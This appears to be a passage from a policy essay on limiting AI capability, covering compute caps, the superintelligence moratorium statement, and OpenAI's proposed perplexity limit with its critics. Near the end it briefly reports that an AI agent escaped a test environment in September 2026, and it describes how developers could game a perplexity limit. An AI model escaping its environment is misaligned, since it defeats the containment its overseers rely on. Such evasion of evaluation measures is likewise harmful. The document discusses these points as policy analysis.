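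Grok-3 passed Aguirre's training limit five months later. A government that adopted the limit now would have to decide what to do about the models already above it. Aguirre wanted the limit in place before anyone crossed it because, he warned, withdrawing a capability is exceedingly difficult once people are using it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement that did not specify an amount of compute. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

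This is a moratorium rather than relinquishment because it would end when its conditions were met. It was short enough that people who disagree about almost everything else could easily sign it, but a law would have to define superintelligence and specify who decides whether scientists agree. No government has enacted it. Some AI company employees have also asked for restraint. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) counts 1,134 who joined a call for it in July 2026.

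### Why algorithms are harder to restrict

Eight Google researchers introduced the now-standard transformer design in a 2017 paper about machine translation. Their larger model took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs. A review board looking for AGI projects would have seen a better translation program, and the training run used far less compute than any cap now under discussion would allow. The case illustrates McGinnis's point that it is hard to tell in advance which discoveries will advance AI.

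A compute cap becomes weaker once someone has made such a discovery. In a footnote, Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He concedes that if the same rate applied to highly capable general models, a cap would not stay useful for very long.

The agency could lower the cap to compensate, but it would then have to monitor more people. Improving hardware causes the same difficulty. Aguirre estimates that a single top consumer graphics card could reach his speed limit in about a decade.

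Governments could also try to stop researchers from publishing. Commercial secrecy has already limited some publication. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. Secrecy may slow outsiders, but it doesn't stop a company from using its own discoveries. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) writes that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If so, a ban on algorithmic research would have to cover what AI systems do inside a company as well as what its employees publish.

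### Was ChatGPT the "AGI Sputnik"?

Goertzel and Pitt expected governments to regulate AGI only after a dramatic achievement, and thought a treaty might then come too late. The closest event to this was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), policymakers in Washington have been pushing for AI regulation or putting it off ever since. GPT-3 had impressed specialists in 2020 but had no comparable effect on politics.

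| Measure | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures take effect | August 2023 | 8.5 |
| US executive order on AI (revoked in January 2025) | October 2023 | 11 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 32 |
| California's SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | 37 |
| European Commission can enforce the EU duties | August 2026 | 44 |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | January 2027 | 49 |
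| US federal law on frontier models | None by early December 2026 | More than 48 |
| Treaty limiting AI capability | None by early December 2026 | More than 48 |

The first half of the prediction holds up well, because none of these measures came before ChatGPT, though the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021. Some countries then adopted rules fairly quickly. China was the fastest, but its rules were mainly about speech. In September 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT, the Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable AI may become.

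The real Sputnik also led to a race before a treaty. The Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, and within a year the United States had created NASA and the agency now called DARPA. The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, opened for signature in January 1967, more than nine years after the launch. On the same schedule, a treaty limiting AGI would open for signature in early 2032.

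Whether that would be too late depends on how soon AI no longer needs its human developers. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). If he is right, Goertzel and Pitt's second prediction is likely to come true as well, unless governments negotiate much faster than they did over outer space.

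Public opinion is no longer much of an obstacle to limits, at least in the United States. More Americans are concerned than excited about AI, and Aguirre wrote in 2024 that polls showed a strong majority against building machines smarter than people.

Even so, most Americans might not vote for a moratorium. A person can dislike the idea of such machines and still prefer safety tests to a halt, or care more about prices when voting. People in Asia and Latin America also tend to be more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A worldwide limit might therefore have the least public support in some of the countries whose cooperation it needs.

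### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders gave much the same reasons against a halt as the early pessimists had. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that superintelligence would bring tremendous benefits, that it was getting cheaper to build, and that more and more groups were trying to build it. They thought stopping it "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work.

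On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman took a different position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that AI companies should set limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. But they want to keep building smarter AI, and Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman said in September that pacing does not mean stopping innovation.

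For a yardstick, they chose perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The tester shows the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss *L* is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* tokens:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Perplexity is e^*L*. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability means a minimum perplexity.

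A limit on perplexity avoids the main weakness of a compute cap, which is that a better algorithm can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. The stronger model has lower perplexity, so it reaches the limit sooner. OpenAI's figures suggest that this matters. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the scores of 13 models on code from OpenAI's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

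Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. A limit on loss would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

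A perplexity limit that allowed OpenAI's GPT-4o would probably also have allowed the company's more capable o3. The two models had roughly the same pre-training loss, Lorica notes, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

An estimate from open-weight models suggests that such a limit would still slow progress considerably, though perhaps by no more than half. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this would apply to closed models, especially if a cap led companies to focus entirely on later stages of training.

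Developers could game a perplexity limit without much difficulty. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would give almost no probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would make it look much less capable than it was. An auditor could catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit as part of a larger scheme, though they think other ways of pacing AI would work better.

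Companies would also need to agree on a test. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which competitors can't use. If everyone shared one set of text, someone might train on it. Pachocki acknowledged that comparing companies is difficult. He also conceded that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, since some text is unpredictable no matter how intelligent the reader is.

These are problems with the measure, and Kaplan does not reject limits themselves. Two of the leading American developers now publicly accept that some limit on capability may be necessary, which few early writers expected of the companies building AI. OpenAI also says that in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". So a leading company will sometimes stop without a law requiring it to, at least briefly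 and after an accident.

The education writer Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is nearly right about the proposal as it stands. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to companies that didn't. Without answers, each company would have to decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough, while its competitors caught up.
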